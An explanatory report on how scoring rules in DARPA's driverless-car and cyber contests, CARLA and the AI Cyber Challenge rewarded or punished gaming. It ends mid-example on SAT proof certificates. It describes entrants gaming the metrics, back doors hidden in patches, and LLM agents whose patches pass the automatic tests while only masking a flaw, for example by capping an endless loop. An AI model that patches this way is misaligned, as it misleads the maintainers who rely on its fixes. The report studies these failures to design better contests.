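Boss's software raised a counter each time an attempt to make progress failed, and a higher count allowed riskier manoeuvres. If the vehicle got stuck in a lane, it first tried to reach points a little further ahead. If that failed, it backed up about 10 metres to view the obstruction from a different position and tried again. After further failures, it treated the road as blocked and made a U-turn. As a last resort, if it had not moved a metre in five minutes, it made a short random movement to try to clear a false reading.

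Boss used its recovery system 17 times in the final. The mildest level of recovery was enough in 14 cases, and onlookers would generally not have noticed. The other three took up more than half of the 11 minutes Boss spent recovering. They included two U-turns that Boss made because its software wrongly classified the lane as blocked by traffic. The U-turns added 2 miles to the drive.

Accepting more risk after each failure serves the builders' aim of a vehicle that "never gives up", and it is good engineering for a race that penalises delay and removes vehicles that block the road. A sponsor may not want the same behaviour on a public street, where a confused vehicle may do better to stop and call for help. A contest could test for this by including situations in which stopping is the right response and giving full marks for it.

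The race gave the team a strong reason to test. Boss drove more than 3,000 kilometres by itself during development, and the engineers checked it against a playbook of over 250 driving situations. They also ran endurance tests of six hours or 60 miles because the race was that long. One of these tests exposed a 2-millimetre gash in a wire, which could cut all the vehicle's electrical power. The team thought it might never have found the fault otherwise. A sponsor could ask for a playbook like this, including any failures, as part of the gate.

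### Infractions in the ranking: CARLA

In a simulator, organisers can put pedestrians in a vehicle's path and count every infraction automatically. CARLA is a free driving simulator with a public leaderboard for driving software. In the version used for its 2024 challenge, the score on each route was

score = *R* × *P*

*R* is the percentage of the route completed. *P* starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A vehicle that completes its route but runs one red light and hits one car scores 100 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 42.

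The formula has real strengths. Everyone can see the price of each infraction before entering, and a vehicle that never moves scores zero, so the do-nothing baseline is no threat. But each new infraction also reduces the credit for distance already driven. Suppose a vehicle on a 10-kilometre route hits another car once in every 2 kilometres:

| Vehicle stops after | Collisions | Route completed (*R*) | Penalty (*P*) | Score |
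|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 1 | 20% | 0.600 | 12.0 |
| 4 km | 2 | 40% | 0.360 | 14.4 |
| 6 km | 3 | 60% | 0.216 | 13.0 |
| 8 km | 4 | 80% | 0.130 | 10.4 |
| 10 km | 5 | 100% | 0.078 | 7.8 |

The vehicle nearly doubles its score by stopping after 4 kilometres. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024) identifies this flaw in the metric and proposes a change.

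A designer can work out when the flaw matters. If collisions with vehicles happen at random at a steady rate, and a vehicle expects *N* of them over the whole route, its average score after completing a fraction *x* is

100 · *x* · e^(−0.4*Nx*)

In the formula, 0.4 is the share of the score that each collision removes. The expression is largest at *x* = 1/(0.4*N*), so stopping early raises the score whenever *N* is above 2.5. The formula works well for good drivers, but it rewards bad drivers for stopping in the road, which is itself dangerous.

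One fix is to base the penalty on infractions per kilometre. In the example, *P* would then be 0.078 wherever the vehicle stopped, and the score would rise from 3.1 at 4 kilometres to 7.8 at the end. The penalty factors themselves may still be wrong. Under the original factors, a vehicle that finishes after hitting one pedestrian scores 50 and beats a vehicle that drives 45% of the route perfectly. A sponsor who finds that unacceptable also needs a gate, such as a score of zero for any route on which the vehicle hits a pedestrian.

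### What the races gave later vehicles

DARPA wrote in its 2014 retrospective that the effects of its races are not easy to quantify, and nobody can know how the industry would have developed without them. But some connections are easy to trace. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's winning team in 2005, started Google's driverless car project in 2009. Chris Urmson, who led the development of Boss, joined and later ran the project, which became Waymo.

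One of the most useful products of the 2005 race was a new rotating sensor with 64 lasers. Team DAD's vehicle carried it but covered only 26 of the 132 miles. The brothers who ran the team owned Velodyne. Two years later, a 64-laser Velodyne sensor was the main sensor on Boss, and Talos carried one too. Team DAD won nothing for the sensor because the prize was for the fastest time. DARPA did, however, require every team in 2005 to submit a technical paper, which it published so that others could learn from the designs.

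Established manufacturers also used work from the challenges. Oshkosh put technology from TerraMax, its 2005 entry, into a military cargo truck that it demonstrated in January 2006. The team that built Boss began working with Caterpillar on driverless mining trucks.

The races did much less to show how to establish that a driverless vehicle is safe. Two years after winning, Urmson and colleagues wrote that neither systems engineering nor automated software checking could yet validate such complex vehicles. They also wanted vehicles that could detect their own faults and recognise when they were unfit to drive. Their race had included no pedestrians, traffic lights or bumper-to-bumper traffic. Companies such as Waymo later had to gather evidence of safety on public roads.

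## Writing a formula that joins security to working service: the Cyber Grand Challenge

From 2014 to 2016, DARPA ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for machines that find and repair software flaws without human help. People did this work slowly, by hand, and DARPA (2016) cites estimates that a flaw typically survived for ten months before anyone found and fixed it. More than 100 teams entered, according to DARPA's *CGC*, and a 24-hour qualifying event in June 2015 reduced them to seven. The final took place in Las Vegas in August 2016, with prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. Reuters' *Geeks win millions for teaching computers to battle each other* (2016) puts the cost of the whole effort at $55 million.

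DARPA supplied small network programs, such as a mail server, that its contractors had written with deliberate flaws. The programs ran on a stripped-down operating system with seven system calls (Linux has more than 300), so the results apply only loosely to ordinary software. In the final, each machine had to keep its own copies running while six rivals attacked them. It could replace a program with a repaired version, called a patch, and attack the rivals' copies. To get credit for an attack, it had to crash the rival's program in a controlled way or read secret data from it. A computer could check either result, which mattered because there were far too many submissions for human judges.

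### Why the designers multiplied

The score for each program was

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the program still does its job at close to its original speed. Security measures whether the program resists attack. Evaluation rewards a machine for proving that flaws exist.

A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, and Price and colleagues had to account for this when they designed the scoring. Security and evaluation each ran from 1 to 2. If the designers had added the three terms, a machine that switched a program off would have scored 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, the same as a machine whose working program a rival had broken into (1 + 1 + 1). Multiplying the terms gives the first machine 0 and the second 1. DARPA's *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, the brochure for the final, shows the score as the volume of a box,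 which is zero if any side is zero.

To measure availability, each program's author also wrote a generator that produced thousands of requests and checked the replies. The referee mixed these requests with the attacks, so a machine could not easily answer the tests and block everything else. Availability was the lower of two marks, one for correct replies and one for performance. The performance mark depended on the largest of the extra memory, the extra processor time and a quarter of the extra file size. In the qualifier, the first 10% of overhead carried no penalty, and a patch that doubled memory use or processor time scored zero.

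Multiplying the terms in a scoring formula makes a quality essential only if its term can be zero. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, the security term could be zero in the qualifier but not in the final.

### Two versions of the rule

For the qualifier, the authors of the 131 programs supplied a working attack for every flaw they had planted. These reference attacks decided whether a patch counted at all. If it blocked none of them, security was zero. Otherwise it was

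security = 1 + ½(*R* + *C*)

where *R*, at most 1, is the result against the reference attacks, and *C* is 1 if the patch also blocked every attack that other entrants had submitted, and 0 if not. The designers gave rivals' attacks this minor role because entry was open and online. A team could have registered sham entrants, had them submit attacks it already knew how to block, and collected security points for blocking them.

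The final had 96 rounds and no reference attacks, because the designers expected the machines to keep changing their programs, so that a reference attack would stop working after the first round. A machine's security score was now 2 if no rival broke into its program that round, and 1 if any did. Its evaluation score was 1 plus the share of rivals it broke into.

Price and colleagues calculate what four types of entrant would score for one program under each rule. For the final, they assume only two teams, one of which does nothing.

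| Type of entrant | Qualifier | Final, against an idle rival | The idle rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced: patches and attacks | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Defence only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Offence only | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Under the final's rule, patching does not raise any score in the table. A balanced entrant scores no higher than one that only attacks, and an entrant that repairs every flaw gets the same score as one that repairs none.

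The real final penalised defenders more than the table shows, because each patch took its program offline for a round, which scored zero. The designers wanted to reflect the harm downtime does in the real world and to give rivals time to inspect the new version. A defender therefore always lost a round's points by patching, but lost points for an unpatched flaw only if a rival exploited it. This seldom happened, as the machines proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 challenge sets, each made up of the programs for one service.

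Reference attacks would probably have failed against patched services, as the designers expected, but they would still have worked against unpatched ones, which were the services that needed a penalty.

### Third place for doing nothing

DARPA published the data from every round, and in 2017 an analyst used it to calculate what a machine would have scored if it had connected and then done nothing. The final multiplied each score by 100, so the machine would have earned 200 points per service per round, or 100 in rounds when any team had a working attack on that service. Its total would have been about 258,500 points.

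| System | Points |
|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| *Doing nothing (estimate)* | *258,500* |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 |
| Galactica | 247,534 |
| Jima | 246,437 |
| Crspy | 236,248 |

An idle machine would therefore have taken third place and $750,000. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), written by the team that built Mechanical Phish, makes the same calculation with a harsher assumption. It assumes that once an attack on a service had worked, it would keep working as long as the service was in play. It estimates that the idle machine would have scored 255,678, which is still third.

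The analyst cautioned that the calculation takes the organisers' scores as correct and may miss attacks that would have worked on an untouched service but failed because every rival had already patched. The idle machine's margin over Mechanical Phish is 4,048 points, so 41 more successful attacks, each on a different service or in a different round, would have removed it. Team Shellphish doubts that patches hid many attacks, because Mayhem patched only 10 programs and so remained an easy target.

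Mayhem's results also provide some direct evidence of how a do-nothing entrant would have scored. Mayhem captured its last flag in round 49, and a fault kept it offline for most of the second half. Yet over the last 46 rounds it scored about 125,000 points, more than any rival except Xandra. It was close to a do-nothing entrant by then, though it had a few patches in place.

The analyst still thought the design was sound, and blamed the result on the difficulty of the task and the immaturity of the machines. Without reference attacks, a machine could pull ahead consistently only by producing both a patch and a proof, and to write a proof it had to identify the flaw in the program. DARPA wanted this kind of analysis more than generic protection, which already existed. This is a good argument for rewarding proofs heavily, but not for giving full security marks to a service with a known, unrepaired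 flaw.

### When a patch paid for itself

A flawless patch lost 200 points through downtime and saved 100 points for each round in which an attack would otherwise have succeeded, so it had to stop attacks in more than two rounds to produce a net gain. For the 62 services that no rival broke into, every patch lost points. Attacks on the other 20 succeeded in an average of about 13 rounds each, so an early patch saved far more points than it lost. But it was not known in advance which services those would be.

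Patches were also rarely flawless. The average service was in play for about 17 rounds. If a machine patched every service at once and its patches reduced availability by 5%, it would average about 1.79 points per service per round, excluding points for attacks. A machine that patched nothing would average 2 points minus the share of rounds in which rivals broke into its services. Patching everything is therefore better only if rivals would break into an unpatched service in more than 21% of rounds, and in the final they did so in about 18%.

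Mayhem's builders had reached a similar view. Brumley (2018) recalls in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that leaving a flawed program unpatched could be the better choice if the patch's overhead exceeded 5%.

Team Shellphish wrongly expected rivals to break into about 70% of the services, roughly the share that machines had crashed in the qualifier, so it had Mechanical Phish patch everything it could. Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 of the 82 services, then had to withdraw 10 that broke the program and 7 that slowed it too much. The team lost about 17,000 points to downtime alone. The team estimated that Mechanical Phish would have come second with 267,065 points if it had never patched, and first with 271,506 if it had patched each service only after attacking it. These figures assume that the other six machines would have behaved the same way.

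By its builders' count, Mechanical Phish captured the most flags and had the fewest services broken into, both of which the contest was meant to encourage. It still finished behind a machine that had left most of its programs unchanged and spent much of the second half offline.

Price and colleagues conclude that the best strategy was to patch a service once someone had successfully attacked it. That is a poor strategy to build into a security system, since the first successful attack may steal the data.

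### Measurements the teams could not see

DARPA kept its official tools for measuring performance secret in the qualifier so that nobody could tune a patch to them. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) shows how this could hurt an entrant. The security company's machine ranked second for flaws found and fourth for the security of its patches. The company's own measurements gave it 106 points, enough for second place. Its official score was 21.36, which put it ninth, and only seven teams qualified.

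The engineers had measured their patches' overhead and concluded that the main problem was memory, so they changed the patches to use less memory and more processor time. For their slowest method, they had measured a median of 33% extra processor time and 69% extra memory. DARPA's tools measured 76% extra processor time and 28% extra memory for the company's patches. Only the worse figure counted, so the engineers had been increasing the overhead that determined their score. They could have checked their measurements against the official tools at two practice events, but their patching software wasn't ready in time.

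The finalists had similar trouble. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* gave teams a way to estimate overhead, with a warning that the real measurements were more precise, but DARPA did not tell them how it would convert overhead into a penalty. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Phish*, describe practice sessions with the official system that began without notice and lasted about 30 minutes, or five rounds. One began while the team's database was offline, so its members used paper notes to coordinate the machine's parts. The paper accepts that secrecy could prevent gaming where people can adapt during an event. But these machines had to run alone, and secrecy mainly left their builders guessing.

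A sponsor can avoid much of this by keeping the test requests secret but publishing the full penalty formula and the program that measures speed and memory.

The measurements were also noisy. In the first round of each service, before anyone could have patched it, all seven machines ran identical programs and should have had identical availability. Team Shellphish found that the averages ranged from 0.9985 for the luckiest team to 0.9824 for the unluckiest, which was Shellphish itself. It calculated that swapping those two teams' luck would make up a 3.2% difference in total score, more than the 2.9% that separated second place from third. Mayhem's win was not in doubt, but DARPA did not confirm third place until 7 August, three days after the final.

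Services also affected one another's measurements. After Mechanical Phish patched one program in round 39, the measured performance of all its earlier patches dropped sharply, and it withdrew them. Its score fell from 2,792 in that round to 1,048 in the next.

### Side effects in play

In the final, each machine could put a filter in front of its services to block hostile traffic. The designers worried that teams would move heavy computation into the filter, where the processor-time measure would not count it, so they added elapsed time to the performance formula. Teams could not estimate this penalty beforehand, which discouraged them from using filters, and all but two left them out, according to Team Shellphish.

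Measuring elapsed time also gave teams something new to attack. One team wrote attacks that captured the flag and then put the victim's program into an endless loop. The loop used up processor time, which could slow the victim's other services and lower their availability. The organisers had capped the number of attacks to prevent teams from flooding each other with traffic, but the cap didn't cover these loops. They never measured how much damage the loops did.

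Another problem was that some programs used so little memory that a single extra page could wipe out the availability score. The organisers therefore padded every program with a PDF file and code that read through it at start-up, which most programs didn't need. Teams learned to strip out the padding and used the savings for generic defences, which make flaws harder to exploit without correcting them. Many patched programs used less memory and time than the originals. On such small programs, the performance penalty couldn't serve its purpose of pushing teams to repair each flaw.

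Each machine could download its rivals' patches, which was meant to expose bad repairs. Price and colleagues found no case in which a team exploited a flaw that another team's patch had introduced by accident. This is weak evidence that the patches were good, because the rules let teams add code that crashed or slowed analysis tools. Team Shellphish did not dare to run its heavier analysis on rivals' patches and knew of no team that did.

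Teams did add deliberate flaws. One team put a decoy in most of its patches, an obvious error that analysis tools could find but attackers could never reach on the contest's hardware. Several rivals wasted attacks on it. Multiple teams also hid back doors in their patches in case a rival copied a patch and ran it as its own, but nobody did. A slide from a conference talk by Shellphish (2016) describes the team's back door as not cryptographically secure but good enough to defeat automatic systems.

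The organisers had expected the back doors, and thought they would at least discourage copying. But the scoring rule did not penalise them, even though no owner would knowingly install a repair with a weakly protected back door. A sponsor that wants usable repairs could have experts read a random sample of each finalist's patches before paying, and disqualify any team that hid a back door.

Failed attacks carried no penalty either. A machine could launch up to ten attacks per round against each rival's copy of a service, and a few teams launched generic attacks whenever they lacked a real one. One team's machine submitted random guesses at secret data, one of which was correct. The useless traffic still used up the target's resources and helped hide real attacks. The successor contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, penalized wrong answers.

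### The designers' lessons

Price and colleagues recommend testing a scoring rule before the event by asking how a few simple types of entrant would fare: one that does nothing, one that only defends, one that only attacks, and one that does some of each or acts at random. This exercise had already led the designers to require that a patch in the qualifier block at least one reference attack, and to penalise replacements in the final so that machines would not rely on constant patching.

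The second of these changes helped make inaction worthwhile, which shows how much the result of such a test depends on the opponents. The two-team example uses a rival that never attacks. A designer should also try rivals that break into a tenth, a third or most of the services, with patches that sometimes fail. The designer would then know, before anyone built a machine, at what point patching stops being worthwhile.

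The designers also advise sponsors to make scores reproducible, so that rerunning a round with the same inputs gives the same result, and to tell entrants exactly what the scoring will measure. They advise against using elapsed time as a measure because it varied so much between identical runs that they had to move the contest's entire infrastructure to another operating system to get stable readings.

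They now think that reference attacks in the final might have given teams more reason to defend. With a working reference attack on every service in every round, an idle machine would have scored 142,200 points instead of 258,500, and under the qualifier's rule it would have scored nothing. Rivals' attacks would still have been necessary. *DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017) quotes a message from Chris Eagle, another of the designers, reporting that machines broke into at least 5 of the 20 services through flaws the organisers had not intended. Attacks written for the planted flaws might well have missed those. A sponsor could also publish the score an idle machine would earn and pay only entrants that beat it.

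### After the contest

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the human tournament at DEF CON, a hacking conference. It finished last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, about 1,300 behind the team above it. The winners scored 113,555. Brumley, whose company built Mayhem, says it was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days.

Mayhem became a commercial product for finding flaws in software. The Stack reports an early $45 million contract to help secure US Department of Defense systems, and lists Cloudflare and Deloitte among the customers. The company had raised $38 million (SiliconANGLE, 2025) by the time Bugcrowd, which organises freelance security testers, acquired it in November 2025. The acquired company had 11 employees at the time, according to CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing*.

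Other results of the contest are free to use. DARPA released all the code that the machines produced in the final, and Team Shellphish published all of Mechanical Phish. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* notes that Trail of Bits converted the contest's programs to run on ordinary Linux so that researchers could keep testing their tools against them. Trail of Bits later came second in the AI Cyber Challenge, according to OpenSSF's *What’s in the SOSS?* (2026).

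## Charging for wrong answers: the AI Cyber Challenge

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a machine could launch useless attacks without penalty. DARPA deducted points for wrong answers in the successor contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Entrants built systems that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to find and repair flaws in real open-source software. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and every false report wastes their time.

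*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the contest using its database, the teams' code and discussions with the organisers and finalists. Its authors include members of the winning team and of Kudu Dynamics, which helped organise the contest.

A semifinal reduced 42 teams to seven. In the final, their systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models. The organisers sent out 53 challenges based on programs such as the data-transfer tool curl. Some required a system to search a whole program, and others only a proposed change to one. The 48 challenges that counted towards the score contained 63 flaws. The organisers had written most of these by hand so that the AI models could not have seen them in training.

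### What each answer earned

The organisers based the points on how much of a developer's time an answer would save.

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that demonstrates a flaw, usually by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes a flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on whether an automatic bug report is right | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

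An entrant that submitted nothing scored zero, whereas an idle machine would have come third in the earlier contest.

The first three types of answer earned full points if submitted immediately, and their value fell steadily to half at the deadline, which came after 12 hours for a whole program and 6 for a change. This could discourage testing, but only slightly. On a six-hour challenge, an hour's delay reduced the value of a correct patch from 6 points to 5.5. A patch with an 80% chance of being right would earn 4.8 points on average if the system submitted it at once, so an hour of testing was worthwhile if it raised that chance above about 87%.

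A patch had to pass the program's functional tests and stop every crash that any team or the organisers had found for that flaw. Each team's discoveries therefore helped test its rivals' patches, and a patch that blocked only one route to a flaw was likely to fail.

A correct bundle earned half the combined value of its demonstration and patch, plus up to 3 points for linking them to a bug report from the organisers. If any link was wrong, the team lost points instead. Zhang and colleagues give the largest loss as 7 points, but DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) removes the bug-report bonus from a wrong bundle, which would limit the loss to 4. If the patch had failed, it was worth nothing and the loss was at most 1 point. Teams submitted 99 bundles and got 8 wrong, 7 of them because the patch failed, so the heaviest penalty hardly ever applied.

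### The accuracy multiplier

DARPA also multiplied a system's points on each challenge by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of its counted submissions that were accurate. If half were accurate, the multiplier was 1 − 0.5⁴, or 0.9375.

| Share accurate (*r*) | Multiplier | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.9375 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 0.8704 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 0.5904 | 41% |

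DARPA meant the multiplier to cancel any gain from inaccurate submissions and to discourage brute force, but it was too lenient to do this reliably. Suppose a system has five right answers on a challenge, worth 20 points, and could submit a doubtful patch that would earn 4.5 points if correct. If it has made no mistakes so far, a wrong patch would lower its score by about 0.015 points, so the patch is worth submitting if it has more than a 1 in 300 chance of being right. If the system already has five wrong answers, another would take off about 0.5 points, and the break-even chance rises to 10%. Further wrong answers never raise it much above that.

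Some errors carried no penalty. A patch that stopped the crash but failed the functional tests didn't affect accuracy, because developers routinely revise patches after automatic tests reject them. Errors also didn't lower a system's score on a challenge where it got nothing right, since it had no points there to lose. But a working patch that duplicated another counted as inaccurate, because a maintainer would have to read both.

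The scoring of verdicts on bug reports had a similar weakness. Of the 13 reports the organisers sent out, 8 were correct. A system that immediately answered "correct" every time would have earned nearly 8 points before penalties, the third-best result in that category. The best team earned 9.7. A sponsor could make this strategy worthless by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect reports and deducting a point for each wrong verdict.

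### A small penalty that changed the podium

| Team | Final score | Points lost to the multiplier | Patches counted | Patches accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 0.4 | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 0.6 | 24 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 16.3 | 63 | 31.7% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 13.5 | 60 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 0.1 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 0.3 | 4 | 75.0% |
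| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.1 | 3 | 33.3% |

Without the multiplier, Theori would have scored 227.0 points and Trail of Bits 220.0, assuming both teams still submitted the same answers. With it, Theori finished third and won $1.5 million, while second place paid $3 million.

The finalists disagreed about how aggressively to submit, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), published just before the results. Nearly half of Theori's counted submissions were wrong, and it lost only 7% of its points for them. The penalty still mattered because second and third place were so close. Two of the seven teams submitted large numbers of bad patches despite the penalty. Zhang and colleagues trace most of these to bursts on one or two challenges, probably because the systems produced patches in parallel without properly checking for duplicates.

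### Running for 143 hours

Most of the gap between the teams' scores came from differences in stability. Team Atlanta scored in all seven phases of the final. Trail of Bits' score stopped rising after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth, probably because a challenge based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, filled about a terabyte of disk space when a system built it. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory, and the system never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for demonstrating flaws but lost most of its patch points because of a submission bug.

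Many of the flaws were not especially hard to find. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with ordinary fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. They conclude that a system reliably applying standard methods could have finished in the top three.

It was reasonable to reward this kind of stability, because a tool that has to run unattended needs it. But rewarding it makes the ranking weak evidence of which system was best at repairing software. A low score could mean that a system couldn't repair a flaw or that it had crashed two days earlier, and the records often don't show which. The failures happened even though the organisers had held three unscored practice rounds. A sponsor that wants to measure both stability and repair ability could rerun each finalist on the challenges it missed, restarting it after every crash, and publish that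 result beside the official score.

### Patches that pass every test

Zhang and colleagues also tested two simple repair agents on all 63 flaws, Claude Code (a general coding agent from Anthropic) and MultiRetrieval (a small agent taken from Team Atlanta's system). Each agent received an input that triggered the flaw and the resulting crash report. It had three attempts at each flaw, with up to three patches per attempt. The automatic checks tested whether the patched program still built, no longer crashed on that input and passed its functional tests. Two experts then examined the patches that passed.

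| Agent | Flaws patched, by the automatic checks | Flaws patched, after human review | Share rejected by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 38% |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 | 46% |

MultiRetrieval did better than Claude Code on the automatic checks but worse in human review. A contest that relied on the automatic checks would have given the prize to the wrong agent.

The rejected patches failed in various ways. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, the agents often set a fixed limit on repetitions without fixing the cause. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at edges. Another, in a program that unpacks archives, rewrote links that it should only have checked. A patch to a third program fixed the crash by removing one line, but this introduced a memory leak.

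The agents used AI models from 2025, so the exact rates are already dated. The underlying difficulty remains, because tests check only some inputs, while a correct patch must remove the flaw and change nothing else for every input. An agent that keeps trying until a patch passes also selects for patches whose faults the tests miss. Choosing a winner by an imperfect score creates the same problem.

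The best finalists did better than these agents, but roughly a fifth of the patches from Trail of Bits and a sixth of those from Team Atlanta were inaccurate. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several crash inputs, fuzz the patched program or have a language model criticise the repair. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, and all 11 of its patches were accurate, but 11 patches are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as about 24%.

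Human review is affordable at this scale. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers checked the submitted patches by hand after the contest. Zhang and colleagues needed one person-week of review for each agent. At that pace, one expert could review the finalists' 202 counted patches in about four weeks, a small cost beside $8.5 million in prizes. A larger contest could have experts review a random sample of each team's patches that pass the automatic checks, then reduce the team's patch score by the share the experts reject.

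### Banning fixes that only hide a flaw

DARPA also banned some kinds of patch. One rule, "No Superman Defenses", prohibited unrealistic patches that hide a problem. In DARPA's example, a program releases the same memory twice, and a system might "repair" it by removing every instruction that releases memory. Other rules banned patches that evade the crash detector, add new functions or move the flaw into a separate process.

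Teams could not compare the challenge code with the public original either, because the differences would have helped reveal the planted flaws. Finally, DARPA banned teams from exploiting the scoring algorithm without addressing vulnerabilities, and admitted it could not rule out loopholes. Violations could lead to disqualification, but a team could ask the organisers in advance whether its strategy was acceptable.

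These rules covered tricks that had gone unpunished in the Cyber Grand Challenge, such as back doors hidden in patches. They are harder to apply when an AI system writes a patch with no human involved. For example, the system might hide an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions, which the team may not have intended. Disqualifying the team would be too harsh, but giving it full points would reward a bad repair. A sponsor could give no points to any patch that only hides a flaw, and disqualify a team only if its code or records contain evidence of a deliberate strategy.

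### Capping the number of reports

DARPA instead capped the number of reports a team could file in its Subterranean Challenge, in which teams sent robots underground to find objects.

Suppose a team has 60 possible sightings. Twenty have a 90% chance of being right, 20 have a 50% chance and 20 have a 10% chance. Each correct report earns one point.

| Reports filed | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with the accuracy multiplier | Score if each wrong report costs one point |
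|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 20 | 18 | 2 | 18 | 18.0 | 16 |
| Best 40 | 28 | 12 | 28 | 27.8 | 16 |
| All 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 28.1 | 0 |

With a cap of 40, the team files its best 40 reports. With the accuracy multiplier and no cap, it scores slightly higher by filing all 60, even though only 2 of the 20 extra reports are right.

A cap on reports is simple to enforce and limits how much anyone has to read. But it doesn't discourage a team with reports to spare from guessing, and the organisers can only set it sensibly if they know roughly how many things there are to find. That is easy when they placed the objects themselves. But nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, and a tight cap could stop a system from reporting flaws the organisers didn't plant.

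A fixed charge for each wrong answer gives the sponsor more control. If a right answer earns *g* points and a wrong one costs *c*, an answer is worth submitting when its chance of being right is above

*c* / (*g* + *c*)

If a correct patch earns 6 points and a wrong one loses 6, a team gains on average by submitting only if it is more than 50% confident in the patch. A 24-point penalty raises that threshold to 80%. A sponsor can therefore choose the penalty that matches the confidence a maintainer would want. Heavy penalties might discourage teams from trying new methods, which DARPA wanted to encourage, but teams can experiment in unscored practice rounds.

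### Conflicting counts

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Early reports gave these as 77% and 61% because DARPA first said it had planted 70 flaws. It later corrected the total to 63, which makes the figures 86% and 68%. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified, but it is a share of all those planted, and the systems patched 80% of the flaws they found.

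The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with 12 patched. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, reports 27 candidate issues, and outside engineers reproduced all of them. None of the three sources explains why the counts differ. One reason may be that several crashes can come from one flaw, so the count depends on how an analyst groups them. The lists also cover different software. OpenSSF names six affected projects, which account for only 10 of the 25 flaws in the later study. A sponsor could avoid this confusion by publishing a single list and adding each flaw once the software's maintainers have been notified and had time to repair it.

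DARPA's figure of about $152 spent per task is also hard to reconcile with the spending that Zhang and colleagues list, which comes to about $960 per team for each challenge, or $212 for AI models alone. DARPA may have counted tasks differently.

### Paying for use after the contest

DARPA and ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, added $1.4 million for finalists that applied their technology to software important to critical infrastructure. Each team could earn up to $200,000. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and tracked how they worked with each project's maintainers. By the end of the scheme in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. DARPA had paid $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw, although the article describes $10,000 as the limit per project.

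This money rewarded results that a program's maintainers found useful, which the contest couldn't measure. The fourth-placed team has since published its own figures on how maintainers responded to its findings. FuzzingBrain lists 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and repaired 36. The other 19 may be mistakes or may still be waiting for a reply.

All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open-source software. OpenSSF's *AIxCC Part 4* (2026) describes a shared project, OSS-CRS, that aims to let users combine the best parts of different systems. Theori has turned its system into a commercial product, Xint, and Trail of Bits works with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices.

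Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the technology. A Theori researcher told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators didn't understand how the systems would work on their equipment, and others couldn't get permission to use them. The teams also had to change their systems after the contest to produce easy-to-read reports. In the final, a system could attach a plain-language explanation to its findings, but DARPA gave no points for it.

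## Asking for proofs that a machine can check

The AI Cyber Challenge penalized wrong patches so lightly that submitting a patch that was unlikely to work could raise a team's score. Some annual research contests for verification tools are much stricter. These tools are programs that try to settle whether a stated property holds for every possible input. Trials cannot show that a failure is extremely rare, but a proof covers even the inputs that nobody has tried. The contests withhold points until another program has checked a certificate, deduct 15 or 16 times as many points for a wrong answer as they award for a right one, or do both.

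### Proofs that a formula has no solution

A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and looks for values that make the whole formula true. Anyone can check the values it finds by substituting them into the formula. A claim that no such values exist is harder to check, because a formula with just 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations of values, far too many to try.

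The SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* therefore make solvers in every track print any solution they find, and solvers in the Main track must also prove each claim that no solution exists. A tiny example shows how such a proof works. Suppose a formula has four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. *a* or *b*
2. *a* or not *b*
3. not *a* or *b*
4. not *a* or not *b*

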